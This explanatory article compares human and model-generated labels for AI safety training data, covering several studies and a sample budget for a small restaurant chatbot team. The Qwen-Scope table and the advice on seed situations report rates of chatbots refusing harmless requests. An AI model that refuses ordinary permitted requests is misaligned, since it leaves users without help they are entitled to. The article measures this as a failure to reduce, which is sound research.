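On Anthropic's preference data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when humans labeled a targeted 6% of the pairs. Human labels on the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. A chatbot trained with the targeted labels had a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 55.7% for one trained on all the human labels.

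The human labels needed extra weight to have this effect. Xu and colleagues normally repeated each one four times in the training data and left out many doubtful machine labels. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds with these steps, but only to 75.8% without them. Human examples may also have had too little weight in the fixed-budget mixtures, where synthetic examples usually outnumbered them.

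These accuracy figures are probably too optimistic, because nobody labelled anything new. The researchers took the "human" labels from the existing dataset, after reversing the 25% that conflicted with a reward model's output. The corrected labels would be easier for another reward model to match than people's actual choices. The method also isn't necessarily cheap, since labelling 6% of the dataset's 161,000 training pairs at $1.30 each would cost about $12,600.

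Choosing hard cases doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of picking the most informative comments for labelling, and none reliably beat a random choice. They had already filtered the comments by topic, so there may have been little left to gain from choosing among them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added newly checked preference pairs. Pairs checked by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3.

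In a second test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they also followed a detailed protocol and could consult search engines and language models. The protocol made the annotators responsible for the final decision, unlike the undeclared AI use among contractors described earlier. But careful checking takes longer, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal cost.

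### Policies, seeds and review

A few hours spent on the harm policy can affect every machine label that follows. When Hakimi and colleagues used a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, GPT-5.2 labeled 30.2% of the comments as hostile. People had agreed poorly on that question in a pilot, so the researchers split it into whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed those people negatively. The share fell to 21.8%, and machine labels clearly beat human ones as training data only with the two questions. A developer can use such a pilot to find a vague rule before a model applies it 26,000 times.

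People can also decide which situations the generator should cover. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, describes an automated way to find gaps in safety data. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, had a language model write new examples about those concepts, and kept only those that activated the intended feature.

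The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety examples:

| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

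A set of 8,000 examples that included the targeted ones did nearly as well as 120,000. But the improvement came entirely from fewer needless refusals, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than with the other two sets of 8,000. The "existing" examples were also synthetic, with prompts from GPT-4 and replies mostly from GPT-3.5. The experiment therefore supports choosing examples carefully but doesn't compare people with models.

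A small team without such a tool can write the seed situations by hand. The restaurant staff who answer complaints would know about the regular who threatens to post a driver's photo, or the parent who panics about sesame. The seed situations should include harmless requests that sound alarming, since targeting helped most with needless refusals.

After a model generates replies, people can concentrate on checking the risky ones. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, did this for a collection of 502,818 examples in five European languages. Language experts wrote the generation prompts, and a second expert reviewed a batch of the output without knowing how it had been made. They revised the prompts until the output was good enough. For most of the datasets, two people then graded 50 or 60 examples per language. For the three safety datasets, the team reviewed all 5,414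 pairs, about 1% of the collection. In one of these safety datasets, which has 1,250 pairs, team members wrote the harmful prompts and a model wrote the safe replies.

In sample checks of one dataset, about 28% of the Italian examples got poor grades, often because the request lacked necessary details. A sample of 50 could easily miss a dangerous reply, which is a good reason to read every safety example when there are only a few thousand.

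All nine models trained on the collection scored 4 to 28 points higher on a multilingual safety test than the same models trained on the original English sources. This doesn't show how much the review contributed, because the language and many of the replies had changed too. One of the original sources also pairs harmful requests with unsafe replies. If the comparison models trained on those replies, that would explain part of the gap.

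Test sets may be the most important use of people's time. Hakimi and colleagues needed 1,200 comments, each labelled by several people, to find out that the machine labels worked better. Without a human test set, they could have shown only that classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels agreed with GPT-5.2. An outside expert later relabelled 120 of the comments and agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them.

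### Paying scholars to write

In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, a forum post from November 2026, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters argues for spending much more on human writing. The post argues that AI companies can easily afford this and already pay professionals for examples of ordinary office work. It proposes hiring scholars and moralists from many traditions to explain in detail how they would approach hard moral questions, and to play the assistant in long recorded conversations, which are quicker to produce than essays. The post objects to model-written documents because they are less diverse than human writing and have a recognisable style.

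The proposal is attractive for safety because many disputes about what makes a good reply are about values, and a single generator may give the same kind of answer to all of them. Human authors could explain why they disagree. But the post reports no experiments, and the results of *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that model-written reasons can also improve behaviour a great deal. High pay would not guarantee human-written text unless the project also checked for undeclared AI use.

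Cost is the other objection. testingthewaters suggests collecting perhaps 2 gigabytes of text or more, and 2 gigabytes is roughly 330 million words. If scholars write 500 words an hour and are paid $50 an hour, that much text would take 660,000 hours and cost $33 million. Recording conversations at 2,000 words an hour would lower the cost to about $8 million. At the token prices in the fixed-budget study, the 8-billion-parameter generator could write as much text for about $36, though probably not with a scholar's depth.

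A useful collection could be much smaller. Anthropic's advice dialogues, which had a large effect on Claude's behaviour, contained about 3 million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words. At 500 words an hour, human authors would need 4,500 hours to write that much, at a cost of $225,000. A large company could pay for this as an experiment and compare the result with model-written advice. A small team could instead ask a few experts to write difficult test cases and explain what a good answer should consider.

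### An example for a small team

Suppose the restaurant's developers have $10,000 for safety data and testing, and pay everyone $50 an hour. The following allocation is an illustration that no study has tested, and the working speeds are guesses.

| Job | What the money buys | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm policy | Draft, pilot on real complaints, revision | 20 | $1,000 |
| Seed situations | 300 seeds at 6 minutes each | 30 | $1,500 |
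| Generation and machine labels | About 19,600 pairs at $0.0102 | – | $200 |
| Disputed cases | 1,000 pairs, three people each, 1 minute per label | 50 | $2,500 |
| Review of replies | 720 replies checked and corrected, 3 minutes each | 36 | $1,800 |
| Test set | 200 conversations written at 6 minutes each | 20 | $1,000 |
| First safety test | 400 replies from before and after training, three people each | 20 | $1,000 |
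| Two later tests | 200 replies after each update, three people each | 20 | $1,000 |

People receive 98% of the money, but there are still about 11 synthetic pairs for each of the 1,720 pairs and replies that people label or correct. The developers should therefore give the human-checked examples extra weight in training and try more than one weight. If they spent the whole $10,000 on human pairs at $1.30 each, they would get about 7,700 and have nothing left for testing.

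The judge's repeated votes can help find the disputed cases at no extra cost, since a pair with an 18–14 vote is probably harder than one with a 32–0 vote. But unanimous votes can be wrong, so perhaps 200 of the 1,000 pairs should be chosen at random. The reviewers should read replies about allergies, threats and personal information first, because mistakes there would do the most harm.

The test set must stay out of the training data, and its writers should not reuse the seed situations. With only 200 conversations, a measured unsafe rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The test could detect a large improvement or a serious relapse, but not a fall from 5% to 4%. A team that needs more precision could label fewer disputed pairs and use the money for more test conversations.

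The developers can spend the budget in stages. They could first generate $50 worth of pairs, train the chatbot and run part of the test. If the chatbot still gives out drivers' addresses, they need more seeds about privacy. If it refuses to discuss nut allergies, they need more harmless requests with good answers.
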